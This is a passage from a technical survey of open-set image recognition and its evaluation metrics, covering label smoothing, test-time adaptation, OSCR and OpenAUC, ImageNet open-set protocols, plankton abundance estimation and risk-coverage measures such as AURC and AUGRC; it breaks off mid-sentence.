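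The cause lies in how smoothing changes the target for the network's top class. If the top label is wrong with probability $P_{\text{error}}$, ordinary training pulls the top probability towards $1 - P_{\text{error}}$ on average. Smoothing pulls it towards $(1-\alpha)(1-P_{\text{error}}) + \alpha/K$. The difference is an extra downward push on the top logit:

$$\alpha\left(1 - \frac{1}{K} - P_{\text{error}}\right)$$

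With α = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the push is 0.099 when the chance of error is 1%, but only 0.040 when it is 60%. Answers that are probably right lose more confidence than answers that are probably wrong, so the two groups become harder to separate. Xia and colleagues undid most of the damage after training by rescaling each image's logits according to their overall size.

Their experiments concern mistakes on known classes. For unknown classes, some evidence suggests the opposite. In *SmoothOperator*, Bahavan, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied fine-grained recognition, where the known and unknown classes are all varieties of one thing, such as bird species or aircraft models. They began with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls the features of same-class images together. Adding ordinary label smoothing raised the AUROC of MSP from 74.9 to 76.7 on the easier unknown birds and from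 77.1 to 80.3 on the easier unknown aircraft. On the harder unknown aircraft, the AUROC fell from 75.5 to 74.8.

One possible reason for the disagreement is that Bahavan and colleagues smooth the labels only while the network learns its features. They then train the final layer, which produces the logits, without smoothing.

Their own method varies the amount of smoothing from image to image:

$$\varepsilon_i = \frac{2\varepsilon}{1 + e^{a u_i}}$$

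$\varepsilon$ is the usual amount of smoothing, $a$ sets how strongly the smoothing varies, and $u_i$ is the probability of the most probable wrong class minus the probability of the right class. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $a = 3$, an easy image with $u_i = -0.8$ gets smoothing of 0.37, and a misclassified image with $u_i = 0.4$ gets 0.09. Less smoothing pulls the misclassified image harder towards its own class, and Bahavan and colleagues found that the classes formed tighter and better-separated clusters.

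The gains were small. Adding the method to supervised contrastive learning raised accuracy on aircraft from 81.2% to 83.0%, but raised AUROC on the easier unknown aircraft only from 80.3 to 80.4. On cars, accuracy rose by half a point, while AUROC on the easier unknown car models fell by 0.4. Each result is an average over three training runs, and many of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

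The four training methods they set out to improve also provide a test of the link between labelling known classes and rejecting unknown ones. SpHOR pulls each image towards a point that represents its class, SpHOR-Lite is the same method without Mixup, and ConOSR uses a form of contrastive learning with Mixup. The AUROC figures are for MSP on the easier unknown classes.

| Training method | Birds, accuracy | Birds, AUROC | Aircraft, accuracy | Aircraft, AUROC |
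|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised contrastive | 71.7% | 76.7 | 81.2% | 80.3 |
| SpHOR-Lite | 74.2% | 78.0 | 83.5% | 75.5 |
| ConOSR | 75.9% | 79.4 | 85.7% | 82.8 |
| SpHOR | 77.1% | 80.8 | 85.8% | 84.4 |

On birds, the methods rank in the same order for accuracy on known classes and for rejection of unknown ones. On aircraft, SpHOR-Lite is more accurate than supervised contrastive learning but almost five points worse at rejection. Comparing SpHOR with SpHOR-Lite shows that mixup improved both accuracy and rejection here, which is consistent with mixup doing no harm on held-out classes in CIFAR-10.

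### Networks that adapt to their test images

In test-time adaptation, a classifier continues to learn after deployment by adjusting itself to the unlabelled images it receives, for example when fog or a dirty lens has changed their appearance. A simple method called Tent makes the network more confident by adjusting its normalisation layers, which rescale its internal signals, to reduce the entropy of the class probabilities. This usually increases the number of correct labels on corrupted images of known classes. But if the images also include unknown objects, the network may become more confident about those too.

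Li and Shelhamer (2026) measured both effects in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*. They took a network trained on CIFAR-10 and gave it batches of 200 images, half from known classes and half from unknown ones. The unknown images came from either SVHN (house numbers) or CIFAR-100. Li and Shelhamer applied 15 types of corruption to all the images, one type at a time and at the highest severity, and reset the network before each type.

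They compared Tent with methods that try to keep unreliable images out of the updates:

- SoTTA learns only from images with high confidence.
- OSTTA skips images on which an update has lowered the network's confidence.
- SAR skips images with high entropy or unstable updates.
- UniEnt sorts images into probably known and probably unknown, then lowers entropy on the first group and raises it on the second.

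| Method | Accuracy, with SVHN | AUROC, SVHN | FPR95, SVHN | Accuracy, with CIFAR-100 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 81.7% | 77.9 | 79.5% | 81.7% | 77.6 |
| Tent | 85.3% | 70.0 | 82.7% | 87.2% | 77.0 |
| SoTTA | 86.3% | 68.1 | 88.8% | 86.7% | 77.7 |
| OSTTA | 85.1% | 74.5 | 79.9% | 86.7% | 77.6 |
| SAR | 85.5% | 80.9 | 75.2% | 86.8% | 80.3 |
| UniEnt | 84.6% | 87.2 | 61.3% | 85.6% | 81.5 |

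Every method improved accuracy. With SVHN as the unknown images, SoTTA gained the most accuracy, 4.6 points, but also lost the most AUROC, 9.8 points. Tent gained 3.5 points of accuracy and lost 7.9 of AUROC. UniEnt gained a little less accuracy but improved AUROC by 9.3 points, and SAR also improved both. With CIFAR-100 as the unknown images, no method lost more than about half a point of AUROC. Li and Shelhamer conclude that current methods struggle to balance classifying known classes and rejecting unknown ones, but these results show that accuracy can improve without AUROC falling.

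They also looked for the entropy threshold that gave the best average of two rates, the share of known images accepted and labelled correctly and the share of SVHN images rejected. At that threshold, SoTTA accepted and correctly labelled 73% of known images and rejected 44% of SVHN images, while UniEnt's rates were 65% and 90%. The methods' built-in filters were often worse at finding unknown images, and SAR's removed only 9% of them.

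Replacing the network's softmax output with a sigmoid also helped. A sigmoid gives each class a separate probability, so all of them can be low at once. Li and Shelhamer retrained the final layer for this output, which left clean accuracy at 93.9%. Tent then reached an accuracy of 85.1% and an AUROC of 83.0 on SVHN, compared with 85.3% and 70.0 under softmax.

The problem was harder on ImageNet, where the researchers did not reset the network between corruptions. The unknown images came from ImageNet-O, a set of classes chosen to fool ImageNet classifiers. Without adaptation, a ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 18.2% and an AUROC of 43.5%, so unknown images tended to score higher than known ones. With equal numbers of known and unknown images, OSTTA raised accuracy to 38.3% but left AUROC at 43.0%, while UniEnt had an accuracy of 35.5% and an AUROC of 50.1%. Tent's accuracy fell to 5.6%, but it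 was only 9.6% with no unknown images in the stream, so they were not the main cause of the drop.

OSTTA's accuracy also fell from 40.1% to 35.0% as the share of unknown images rose from 25% to 75%. The ranking of the methods changed with the data. SoTTA had the worst AUROC on SVHN but by far the best, 78.0, on ImageNet-R mixed with ImageNet-O.

### Why the two abilities rise together or come apart

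Vaze and colleagues explain the link through calibration. A perfectly calibrated classifier is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. With unlimited training data, the usual training loss is lowest for a calibrated classifier, so a network that generalises better should have confidence that better reflects how likely it is to be right. This argument applies only to images like the training images, so it doesn't guarantee that a classifier of cats and dogs will have low confidence when shown a raccoon.

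A second explanation is that good features separate all kinds of objects, including new ones. Wang and colleagues found some support for this in a ResNet-18 trained on four CIFAR-10 classes. Images of the other six classes produced peak activations similar to those of known images in the early layers and differed only in the later layers. Rejecting a new object in a familiar style therefore seems to depend on late features, which the network also uses to choose a label. SVHN images already differed in the early layers, so a detector might catch them without features that separate objects well.

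Features that ignore changes in appearance could make unknown classes harder to reject. A classifier learns to disregard differences that do not affect the label, and if it disregards too much, an unknown object may look like a known one. In Averly and Chao's tests, with a threshold that accepted 95% of clean images, an ordinary ResNet-50 accepted 72% of the paintings and other renditions in ImageNet-R and could label 36% of the whole set correctly. A CLIP version of the network accepted 92% and could label 61% correctly. Its greater tolerance led it to accept more renditions of known objects, which is mostly desirable, but the comparison does not show that it also accepted more unknown objects.

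The adaptation experiments come closer to showing that. In one ImageNet run, Li and Shelhamer put batches of only unknown images between the batches of known ones. As the network adapted, its loss on the unknown images fell by 0.018 on average, meaning that it grew more confident about objects outside its known classes. The drop was small next to a standard deviation of 0.17. The contrast between Tent and UniEnt is more convincing, because the UniEnt they tested was built on Tent and differs mainly in raising entropy on suspected unknown images. With SVHN, this change lowered accuracy by 0.7 points and raised AUROC from 70.0 to 87.2, so most of the harm probably came from making the network confident about every image, not from adapting to the corruption.

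## How can labelling and rejection be scored in one curve?

Plain accuracy ignores rejections and AUROC ignores labels. The correct classification rate (CCR) takes account of both. At a threshold λ, it is

$$\text{CCR}(\lambda) = \frac{\text{known images accepted with the right label}}{\text{all known images}}$$

A known image therefore counts as a failure if its label is wrong or if its score is below the threshold.

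### The OSCR curve

In 2018, Dhamija, Günther and Boult introduced the open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve, which plots CCR against the false positive rate (FPR), the share of unknown images accepted, for every threshold. *OpenAUC* (2022), a paper on open-set metrics, describes it as an adaptation of a curve from face recognition. The ten-image example gives these points, among others:

| Threshold | Known images accepted with the right label | CCR | FPR |
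|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1, 2 | 33% | 0% |
| 0.70 | 1, 2, 5 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.60 | 1, 2, 5, 7 | 67% | 50% |
| 0.30 | 1, 2, 5, 7 | 67% | 100% |

At the right-hand end, the system accepts everything, so CCR equals plain accuracy. The left-hand end shows how many known images the system still labels correctly when it accepts almost no unknown ones. Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther (2022), in *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet*, concentrate on this end because false positives create extra work when a person has to look at every accepted image. They usually draw the FPR axis on a logarithmic scale, which gives the range from 0.1% to 1% as much room as the range from 10% to 100%.

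### The area under the curve

The area under the OSCR curve is the probability that a random known image gets the right label and scores higher than a random unknown image. In the example, images 1 and 2 are correctly labelled and outscore all four unknown images. Image 5 outscores three and image 7 outscores two. That makes 4 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 13 of the 24 pairs of known and unknown images, so the area is 13/24, or about 0.54.

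AUROC was 17/24 because it also counted the four pairs in which image 4 or 9 ranked higher despite its wrong label. The area can never exceed AUROC or plain accuracy (0.67 here).

The difference between AUROC and the area is at most the share of known images that the classifier mislabels, so it is small for a very accurate classifier. *Improved Robustness to Open Set Inputs via Tempered Mixup* (Roady, Hayes and Kanan, 2020) reports both figures for ordinary training. With handwritten digits as the known classes and letters as the unknown ones, AUROC was 0.910 and the area was 0.907. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and Tiny ImageNet as the unknown ones, they were 0.811 and 0.769.

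Roady and colleagues also point out that the area is larger when a system rejects mislabelled known images before correctly labelled ones. For example, exchanging the scores of images 4 and 7 gives the mislabelled image 0.60 and the correctly labelled one 0.80. Accuracy and AUROC stay the same, but the area rises from 13/24 to 14/24. The new scores are also better for a user, because at a threshold of 0.70 the system still accepts one unknown image but labels four known images correctly instead of three.

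### Simpler combinations

Many researchers have used a single number at one threshold instead of a curve, such as the open-set F-measure, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In its simplest version, precision is the share of accepted images that are given the right label, and recall is the CCR. At a threshold of 0.60, precision in the example is 4/7 and recall is 4/6, so the F-measure is 0.62.

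The F-measure can fail to register whether a system rejects unknown images at all. Here are two invented systems tested on 100 known and 20 unknown images:

| Outcome | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Known, accepted, label right | 80 | 80 |
| Known, accepted, label wrong | 20 | 0 |
| Known, rejected | 0 | 20 |
| Unknown, accepted | 0 | 20 |
| Unknown, rejected | 20 | 0 |

Both systems accept 100 images and label 80 of them correctly, so both have an F-measure of 0.80. But A rejects every unknown image and B rejects none. Equal scores are reasonable for someone who cares only about how many accepted images are labelled correctly, but not for someone who wants to find new kinds of object.

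Another version treats "unknown" as an extra class and averages the F-measures of all the classes. This would separate A from B, but with 1,000 known classes the "unknown" class makes up only 1/1,001 of the average. Palechor and colleagues also object that this version sets a separate threshold for each class, so the same image can count as both known and unknown. Researchers often choose those thresholds using the test images and report only the best result.

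Normalised accuracy is a weighted average of accuracy on known images and accuracy on unknown ones. In its plainest form, with a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, it is

$$w \times \text{CCR} + (1-w) \times \text{share of unknown images rejected}$$

The result depends heavily on the weight. Suppose system X never rejects anything and labels 90% of known images correctly, while system Y has a CCR of 78% and rejects 95% of unknown images. With $w = 0.9$, X scores higher, at 81.0% to Y's 79.7%. With $w = 0.5$, X scores 45.0% and Y scores 86.5%. It would be sensible to set $w$ to the share of known images among those the system will see in use, but a developer seldom knows that share in advance.

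The H-score is the harmonic mean of the same two accuracies:

$$H = \frac{2 \times \text{acc}_{\text{known}} \times \text{acc}_{\text{unknown}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{known}} + \text{acc}_{\text{unknown}}}$$

The H-score fixes one fault of normalised accuracy by giving 0 to a system that never rejects, but it still depends on the threshold. In the ten-image example, the same classifier and scores give an H-score of 0.60 at a threshold of 0.70 and 0.36 at 0.40.

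The choice of metric can change a ranking. In *Exploring Dualistic Meta-Learning to Enhance Domain Generalization in Open Set Scenarios*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on three of four picture styles (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) and tested them on the fourth, using each style as the test style in turn. Six classes were known and one was unknown. Of the twelve training methods, SWAD had the lowest average H-score, 71.6, but the fourth-highest area under the OSCR curve, 82.2. Its scores separated the images fairly well, but the preset threshold suited them badly. Wang and colleagues say they report the area because a threshold set by hand doesn't carry over to an arbitrary new style.

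### The theory behind OpenAUC

*OpenAUC* sets out four requirements for an open-set metric. It should check both the label and the score of a known image, check that unknown images get scores that lead to rejection, not depend on a particular threshold, and be a single number. The OSCR curve meets the first three. The paper demonstrates the flaws of the other metrics by constructing pairs of systems that they rank wrongly or score equally.

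The first proof covers the F-measure and Youden's index, which adds two rates computed from the known classes. A system might accept a known image with a wrong label and reject an unknown image. If it instead rejected the known image and accepted the unknown one with the same wrong label, neither metric would change. Repeating this exchange turns system A above into system B.

The second proof is about normalised accuracy, but it uses a different formula from the plain one. The term for unknown images is the share of rejected images that really are unknown, so a system that rejects only one image scores 100% on this term if that image is unknown. A system that rejects nine unknown and three known images scores 75%. If it instead accepts one of the unknown images and one of the known ones, and labels the known one correctly, its score on this term rises to 8/10, or 80%, while the term for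 known images stays the same.

The printed proof doesn't establish the paper's claim that such exchanges can continue until the system rejects no unknown images, because each exchange uses up a wrongly rejected known image. In the example, no such images are left after three exchanges, and the system still rejects six unknown images. With the plain formula, every exchange lowers the accuracy on unknown images, so whether the total rises or falls depends on the weight. The paper's experiments do support a weaker form of the objection, since on two datasets normalised accuracy was highest at a threshold that rejected very few unknown images.

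The third proof shows that no formula combining accuracy and AUROC can always identify the better system. Exchanging the scores of images 4 and 7 changed neither figure, so any function of the two, such as their sum or product, also stays the same, even though one system is better.

OpenAUC itself is the probability that the classifier labels a random known image correctly and ranks it as more familiar than a random unknown image:

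$$\text{OpenAUC} = P\big(\text{label right and } S(x_{\text{known}}) > S(x_{\text{unknown}})\big)$$

This equals the area under the OSCR curve when both use the same labels and confidence score. In the example, both are 13/24. The definition is more general only because the score may come from a separate detector, whereas the original curve used the probability of the predicted class. The pair formula also makes the area easy to compute, because an evaluator can give every mislabelled known image a score below those of all unknown images and then run ordinary AUROC software.

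Further propositions show that the exchanges used in the first and third proofs do affect OpenAUC. Exchanging the scores of a correctly labelled and a mislabelled image always changes OpenAUC if an unknown image's score lies between them. The exchange that the F-measure does not reflect lowers OpenAUC if at least one correctly labelled known image has a score between the unknown image's old and new scores.

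Another proposition shows that if OpenAUC equals $k$ and the threshold rejects a share $a$ of the known images, the system rejects at least $1 - (1-k)/a$ of the unknown ones. With $k = 0.9$ and $a = 0.2$, that is at least 50%, but with $a = 0.1$ the guarantee falls to 0%. The proof uses AUROC, which is never lower than OpenAUC, so using the AUROC value directly gives a guarantee at least as strong.

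The last proposition splits the shortfall into two parts:

$$1 - \text{OpenAUC} = P(\text{label wrong}) + P(\text{label right but ranked too low})$$

In the example, the shortfall is 11/24. Wrong labels account for 8/24 and poor ranking for 3/24, so better labelling would help this classifier more than a better confidence score. The paper also uses the formula to train networks, with blends of known images in place of unknown ones. On Tiny ImageNet, this method reached an OpenAUC of 75.9, compared with 74.3 for the best earlier method, but results varied by about four points between trials.

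The next table gives some of the paper's results on photographs of birds, where the unknown species are either easy or hard to tell from the known ones. GCPL learns a typical example of each class. The F-measure is the simple version above, taken at the threshold that makes it highest.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC, easy / hard | OpenAUC, easy / hard | F-measure, easy / hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
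| Ordinary | 78.1 | 79.7 / 66.9 | 67.2 / 57.8 | 69.0 / 70.8 |
| GCPL | 82.5 | 85.0 / 73.4 | 74.7 / 66.7 | 78.4 / 77.4 |
| ARPL, better training | 85.9 | 83.5 / 72.1 | 76.0 / 66.8 | 81.7 / 80.4 |

With ordinary training, AUROC is 12.8 points lower on the hard species than on the easy ones, but the F-measure is higher. ARPL has a lower AUROC than GCPL but a slightly higher OpenAUC, because it labels more of the known birds correctly.

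OpenAUC averages over all thresholds, as AUROC does, including many that nobody would use. The paper acknowledges this. For self-driving cars, which need to reject nearly all unknown objects, it suggests measuring the area under only the useful part of the curve.

### A large comparison on ImageNet

Palechor and colleagues designed three open-set test protocols by dividing the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Each protocol includes "negative" classes, which a system may see in training as examples of what to reject, and unknown classes, which appear only in the final test.

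| Protocol | Known classes | Negative classes | Unknown classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 116 kinds of dog | 67 other four-legged animals | 166 classes that are not animals |
| 2 | 30 hunting dogs | 31 other hunting dogs | 55 other four-legged animals |
| 3 | 151 mixed classes | 97 mixed classes | 164 mixed classes |

In protocol 1, the known classes are hard to tell apart, but the unknown ones look very different from them. In protocol 3, the known classes are easy to tell apart, but the unknown ones look very similar to them. Protocol 2 lies in between and is small enough to tune settings on with little compute.

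Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, ran 15 combinations of training method and confidence score on each protocol, all with a ResNet-50. The three training methods were:

- ordinary training on the known classes;
- training with a "garbage" class that holds all the negative images;
- the entropic open-set (EOS) loss, which trains the network to give every known class the same probability when it sees a negative image.

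They combined each of these with MSP, the maximum logit, OpenMax, the Extreme Value Machine (EVM) and PROSER. OpenMax lowers the class probabilities of images whose features lie unusually far from their class average. EVM compares distances between classes, and PROSER trains the network further on blends of known images.

The maximum logit had the highest AUROC on all three protocols, but Bisgin and colleagues call it misleading to conclude from this that no more elaborate method is needed. The table shows some of their results on the unknown classes of protocol 1.

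| Training and score | AUROC | CCR at 0.1% FPR | CCR at 1% FPR | CCR at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EOS, maximum logit | 97.9 | 21.1% | 49.6% | 67.3% |
| EOS, PROSER | 95.9 | 33.9% | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| EOS, OpenMax | 95.4 | 36.2% | 58.6% | 67.2% |
| Garbage class, OpenMax | 91.5 | 31.1% | 55.5% | 61.3% |

If the system may accept only one unknown image in 1,000, OpenMax with EOS training correctly labels 36% of the dogs, while the maximum logit, which has a higher AUROC, correctly labels only 21%. At an FPR of 10%, the two perform equally well. So the warning applies mainly to users who can tolerate very few unknown images.

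The fault here comes from averaging over thresholds, not from AUROC ignoring labels, since the two systems have almost the same plain accuracy (68.4% and 68.9%). The area under the OSCR curve also averages over thresholds. All FPRs up to 1% together contribute less than 0.01 to that area, so even a large advantage there would hardly show.

Figures at very low FPRs are also unreliable. Protocol 1 has 8,300 unknown test images, so an FPR of 0.1% means accepting about eight of them, and a few odd photographs can change the threshold a lot. Protocol 2 has 2,750, so the same FPR means accepting fewer than three. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (2026) reports CCR at five FPRs, along with the area, AUROC and accuracy at a fixed threshold. In one result, CCR is 33.6% ± 15.3 at an FPR of 0.1% and 85.3% ± 1.6 at 10%, while the area is 92.8 ± 0.7. CCR is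 identical at 0.01% and 0.1%, probably because the test has too few unknown images to distinguish the two FPRs.

Some curves do not reach low FPRs because a computer rounds a softmax probability very close to 1 to exactly 1. If 5% of unknown images have a score of exactly 1, the only way to accept fewer than 5% is to reject everything. In protocol 3, no network could reach an FPR of 0.1% with MSP. Bisgin and colleagues argue that areas are not comparable when curves stop at different places, and they criticise other researchers for reporting areas without saying how they were computed. Counting pairs gives a definite number if ties count as failures, but an evaluator has to state that rule.

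For tuning, they used another single number, the sum of the CCRs at FPRs of 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100%, counting 0 for any FPR that a system cannot reach. On the unknown classes of protocol 1, OpenMax with EOS would score 2.31 and the maximum logit 2.06. The sum gives the CCR at the strictest threshold (0.1% FPR) as much weight as plain accuracy (100% FPR), which suits some uses much better than others.

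The more elaborate scores lost most of their advantage in protocol 3, where unknown objects resemble known ones. At an FPR of 1%, plain MSP on the network with EOS training had the highest CCR (29.4%).

### Choosing the threshold in advance

A point on the OSCR curve shows what a system could achieve at some threshold. An evaluator finds that threshold by looking at the unknown test images, which an engineer cannot do before deployment. *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement* (Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2024) criticised recent evaluations for tuning thresholds on the test set and proposed operational open-set accuracy. For this measure, the evaluator chooses a threshold using separate known images and a surrogate set of unknown ones, then keeps it fixed for the test. The paper also reports OpenAUC and the area under the OSCR curve, but objects that neither provides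 a threshold.

Choosing the threshold before testing can lower accuracy. If correct labels on accepted known images and rejections of unknown images both count as correct, the best accuracy in the ten-image example is 6/10, at thresholds of 0.60 and 0.70. If 0.40 had been chosen using the validation images, the accuracy would be 5/10. A metric that always uses the best test threshold does not show this loss.

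*COSTARR* (2025), which introduces another open-set method, uses operational accuracy as its main measure because this measure involves predicting a threshold. But the surrogate images have to resemble the unknown images the system will receive. In protocol 3, EOS training with MSP had an AUROC of 91.2 on new images of the negative classes and 83.4 on the unknown classes, so a threshold chosen with the negative classes would probably let through more unknown images than its developer expected.

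### What an average over classes can hide

CCR is an average over all known images. If a system correctly accepts 80% of the images in each of nine classes and none in a tenth, and the classes are the same size, its CCR is 72%. A system that correctly accepts 72% of the images in every class has the same CCR. Palechor and colleagues raise this objection to their own metric, and add that classes with more test images count for more. Averaging the ten class rates would correct for unequal sizes, but would still give 72% for both systems. An evaluator has to report the class rates separately to find the failed class.

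The threshold can make such differences worse. *GHOST* (2025) found that accuracy varied greatly between classes as systems rejected more unknown images, and warns that this could be unfair to the classes that do badly. Raising the threshold rejects most images from a class whose scores tend to be low, but hardly any from a class with high scores. Neither the OSCR curve nor the area under it shows which classes lose accuracy as more unknown images are rejected.

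### An applied case: counting plankton

Ecologists use image classifiers to estimate how common each kind of plankton is in a water sample. In *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked whether the usual ways of choosing a threshold give good estimates. They used three datasets, from two marine imaging instruments and a camera in a Swiss lake. They held out some categories as unknown, including other organisms and things such as bubbles and fibres.

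Their measure, open-set community distortion, compares the true shares $p_i$ of the known kinds and the "unknown" group with the estimated shares $\hat{p}_i$:

$$\text{distortion} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_i \left| \hat{p}_i - p_i \right|$$

If a sample is 50% copepods, 30% snails and 20% unknown, and the system reports 30%, 20% and 50%, the distortion is (20 + 10 + 30)/2 = 30%, or 0.30.

Chen and colleagues drew artificial samples of 500 images with different mixtures and applied thresholds chosen on validation data. The table gives the average distortion with MSP as the score.

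| How the threshold was chosen | Marine animals | Marine algae | Lake plankton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept 95% of known images | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Highest F-measure for detecting unknown images | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Reject 95% of unknown images | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Lowest distortion on validation samples | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

The threshold with the best detection F-measure accepted only 43% of the known marine animals, while the threshold chosen by distortion accepted 92%. The F-measure threshold kept unknown objects out of the counts but also made common animals look rare. For the lake plankton, rejecting 95% of unknown images gave a distortion of 0.52, far worse than the 0.20 from rejecting nothing.

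Both the best threshold and the best score can change. On the lake data, MSP had the highest AUROC, but a score based on an image's distance from the average features of each class had lower distortion (0.09 against 0.12).

The classifier assigned unknown organisms to some known classes more often than others. In the marine animal data, it mostly labelled bivalves, a group that includes mussels, as snails. A sample with many bivalves would therefore falsely raise the snail count, which an average error rate would not show.

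Distortion can also mislead, because errors can cancel out. If the system rejects one snail and labels one bivalve as a snail, the snail count is still right. Such cancelling is acceptable for estimating abundance, but not for deciding what an individual image shows. The best threshold differed even among ecological goals. A threshold chosen to estimate the number of kinds present raised the distortion for marine animals from 0.12 to 0.23.

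Choosing the threshold by distortion worked only when the validation samples resembled the test samples. It did worse than an ordinary threshold when bubbles and fibres made up 20% or 40% of a sample, because the validation samples with unknown images contained no bubbles or fibres. It also worked badly on the test samples when the mixtures followed the original data, in which unknown images made up 10% of the validation samples and 71% of the test samples. When representative validation samples are not available, Chen and colleagues consider it reasonable to start with a threshold that accepts a fixed, high share of known images.

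## How is the risk of undetected errors averaged over thresholds?

On an OSCR curve, a misclassified image from a known class lowers CCR by the same amount whether the system accepts or rejects it, although a user would much rather have it rejected. Selective classification, which dates back to research on character recognition in the 1950s, accounts for this difference. It treats every wrong answer the system accepts as the same kind of failure, whether the image is clean, shifted or from an unknown class.

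### Coverage and selective risk

Two quantities describe a system at a given threshold:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{images accepted}}{\text{all images}} \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\text{accepted images with a wrong label}}{\text{images accepted}}$$

Raising the threshold lowers coverage and should also lower the risk. The table shows what happens as the system accepts the six known images in the ten-image example one by one, starting with the highest score. The last column is the number of errors divided by all six images instead of by the number accepted.

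| Images accepted | Coverage | Errors accepted | Selective risk | Errors / all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 50% | 1 | 33% | 17% |
| 4 | 67% | 1 | 25% | 17% |
| 5 | 83% | 1 | 20% | 17% |
| 6 | 100% | 2 | 33% | 33% |

Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. The area under it, AURC, is the average of the selective risks, here (0 + 0 + 0.33 + 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.33)/6 = 0.19. A lower AURC is better. If the scores were random, the expected AURC would equal the plain error rate, 0.33. If both errors came last, AURC would be 0.09, the lowest possible for a classifier with two errors in six.

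The excess AURC (e-AURC), about 0.10 here, is the actual AURC minus that minimum. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv introduced both measures in 2018.

An evaluator can look at the shortfall at each coverage separately instead of averaging it. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) calls this shortfall the selective classification gap. At a coverage of 67%, a classifier with a perfect ranking would accept only the four correctly labelled images, so its risk would be 0%. The actual risk is 25%, so the gap is 25 percentage points.

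### The case for one score

In 2023, Jaeger and colleagues argued that researchers who detect misclassified images and researchers who detect unknown ones usually want the same thing, which is to catch a classifier's wrong answers. They criticised three habits in how these groups test their methods, and derived a requirement from each:

1. Some evaluations use a metric that ignores the classifier's accuracy, although a confidence score may need a different training method that changes it. A test should use one metric that works for any confidence score and also counts the effect on the classifier.
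2. Many tests include only one source of failure, such as unknown classes. A test should cover a realistic range of shifts.
3. Tests of OOD detection check whether an image is unknown, not whether the classifier's answer is wrong. If the purpose is to catch a classifier's errors, the test should use its actual errors.

Jaeger and colleagues' first point refers to AUROC_f, the probability that a random correctly classified image gets a higher confidence score than a random misclassified one. Suppose one training method gives an accuracy of 90% and an AUROC_f of 0.85, while another gives 80% and 0.90. The second method would rank higher by AUROC_f, though it makes twice as many mistakes. They chose AURC as the common score because it depends on both the number of errors and their positions in the ranking.

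The FD-Shifts benchmark has six sets of known classes: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, wildlife photographs, tissue images and broad groups of ImageNet classes. It includes clean images, corrupted images, new varieties of known classes, data from new sources and unknown classes. For unknown classes, it uses the CIFAR sets, SVHN and Tiny ImageNet in turn, so a class that is known in one test can be unknown in another.

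When FD-Shifts tests unknown classes, it leaves out the known images that the classifier mislabels. In the ten-image example, these are images 4 and 9. A detector of unknown classes should accept them because their classes are known, but a detector of errors should reject them. Without them, every known image has a right label and every unknown image has a wrong one, so both kinds of detector have the same task. The cost is that this part of the benchmark cannot show how a score handles a mixture of mislabelled and unknown images. (Some later versions of AURC use two scores for such mixtures.)

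MSP, the simplest baseline, performed best overall in the 2023 study. Many papers had proposed more elaborate scores, but their advantages did not extend to all the sources of failure.

### How much does a confident error count?

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, agreed that one metric should cover both accuracy and ranking, and used FD-Shifts. But they objected to AURC because a confident error enters the calculation when the system has accepted only a few images, so it makes up a large share of them. In the six-image example, the first error raises the selective risk to 33%, and the risk then falls only because more accepted images dilute the error.

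Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, worked out exactly how much each error counts. If $G$ is the share of images with a lower confidence score than the mislabelled one, the error's weight in AURC is

$$\alpha = -\ln(1-G)$$

The average weight over all images is 1. An error with higher confidence than half of the answers has a weight of 0.69, and one with higher confidence than 99% of them has a weight of 4.6. In a test with 10,000 images, the answer with the highest confidence has a weight of about 9.8 if it is wrong.

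As a result, AURC can improve even when the system's accuracy and AUROC_f both get worse. Traub and colleagues demonstrate this with three rankings of 20 predictions and propose AUGRC as a replacement. The invented systems below follow the same pattern as those rankings, with rank 1 as the most confident answer.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks of the wrong answers | 1, 18, 19, 20 | 12 to 16 | 13 to 16 |
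| Accuracy | 80% | 75% | 80% |
| AUROC_f | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| AURC | 0.195 | 0.106 | 0.077 |
| AUGRC | 0.060 | 0.081 | 0.060 |

B makes more mistakes than A and has a lower AUROC_f, but its AURC is almost half as large. Nearly all of A's AURC comes from its single error at rank 1.

Whether AURC should rank B above A depends on how many images the user needs to accept. If the system accepts the ten most confident answers, B makes no mistakes and A makes one. If it accepts 16, B makes five and A makes one. AURC gives the first case much more weight than AUGRC does.

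### Generalised risk and AUGRC

Traub and colleagues replace selective risk with generalised risk, the share of all images that the system accepts and mislabels. The last column of the six-image table lists it. Unlike selective risk, generalised risk never falls as the system accepts more images, because its denominator stays the same.

They argue that the two risks have different uses. Selective risk is useful to a patient whose scan a system has already accepted, because it is the chance that an accepted result is wrong. Generalised risk is better suited to comparing whole systems, because it is the chance that a new image will lead to an undetected error, before anyone knows whether the system will accept it.

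The area under the curve of generalised risk against coverage is AUGRC. When every error counts equally, it is

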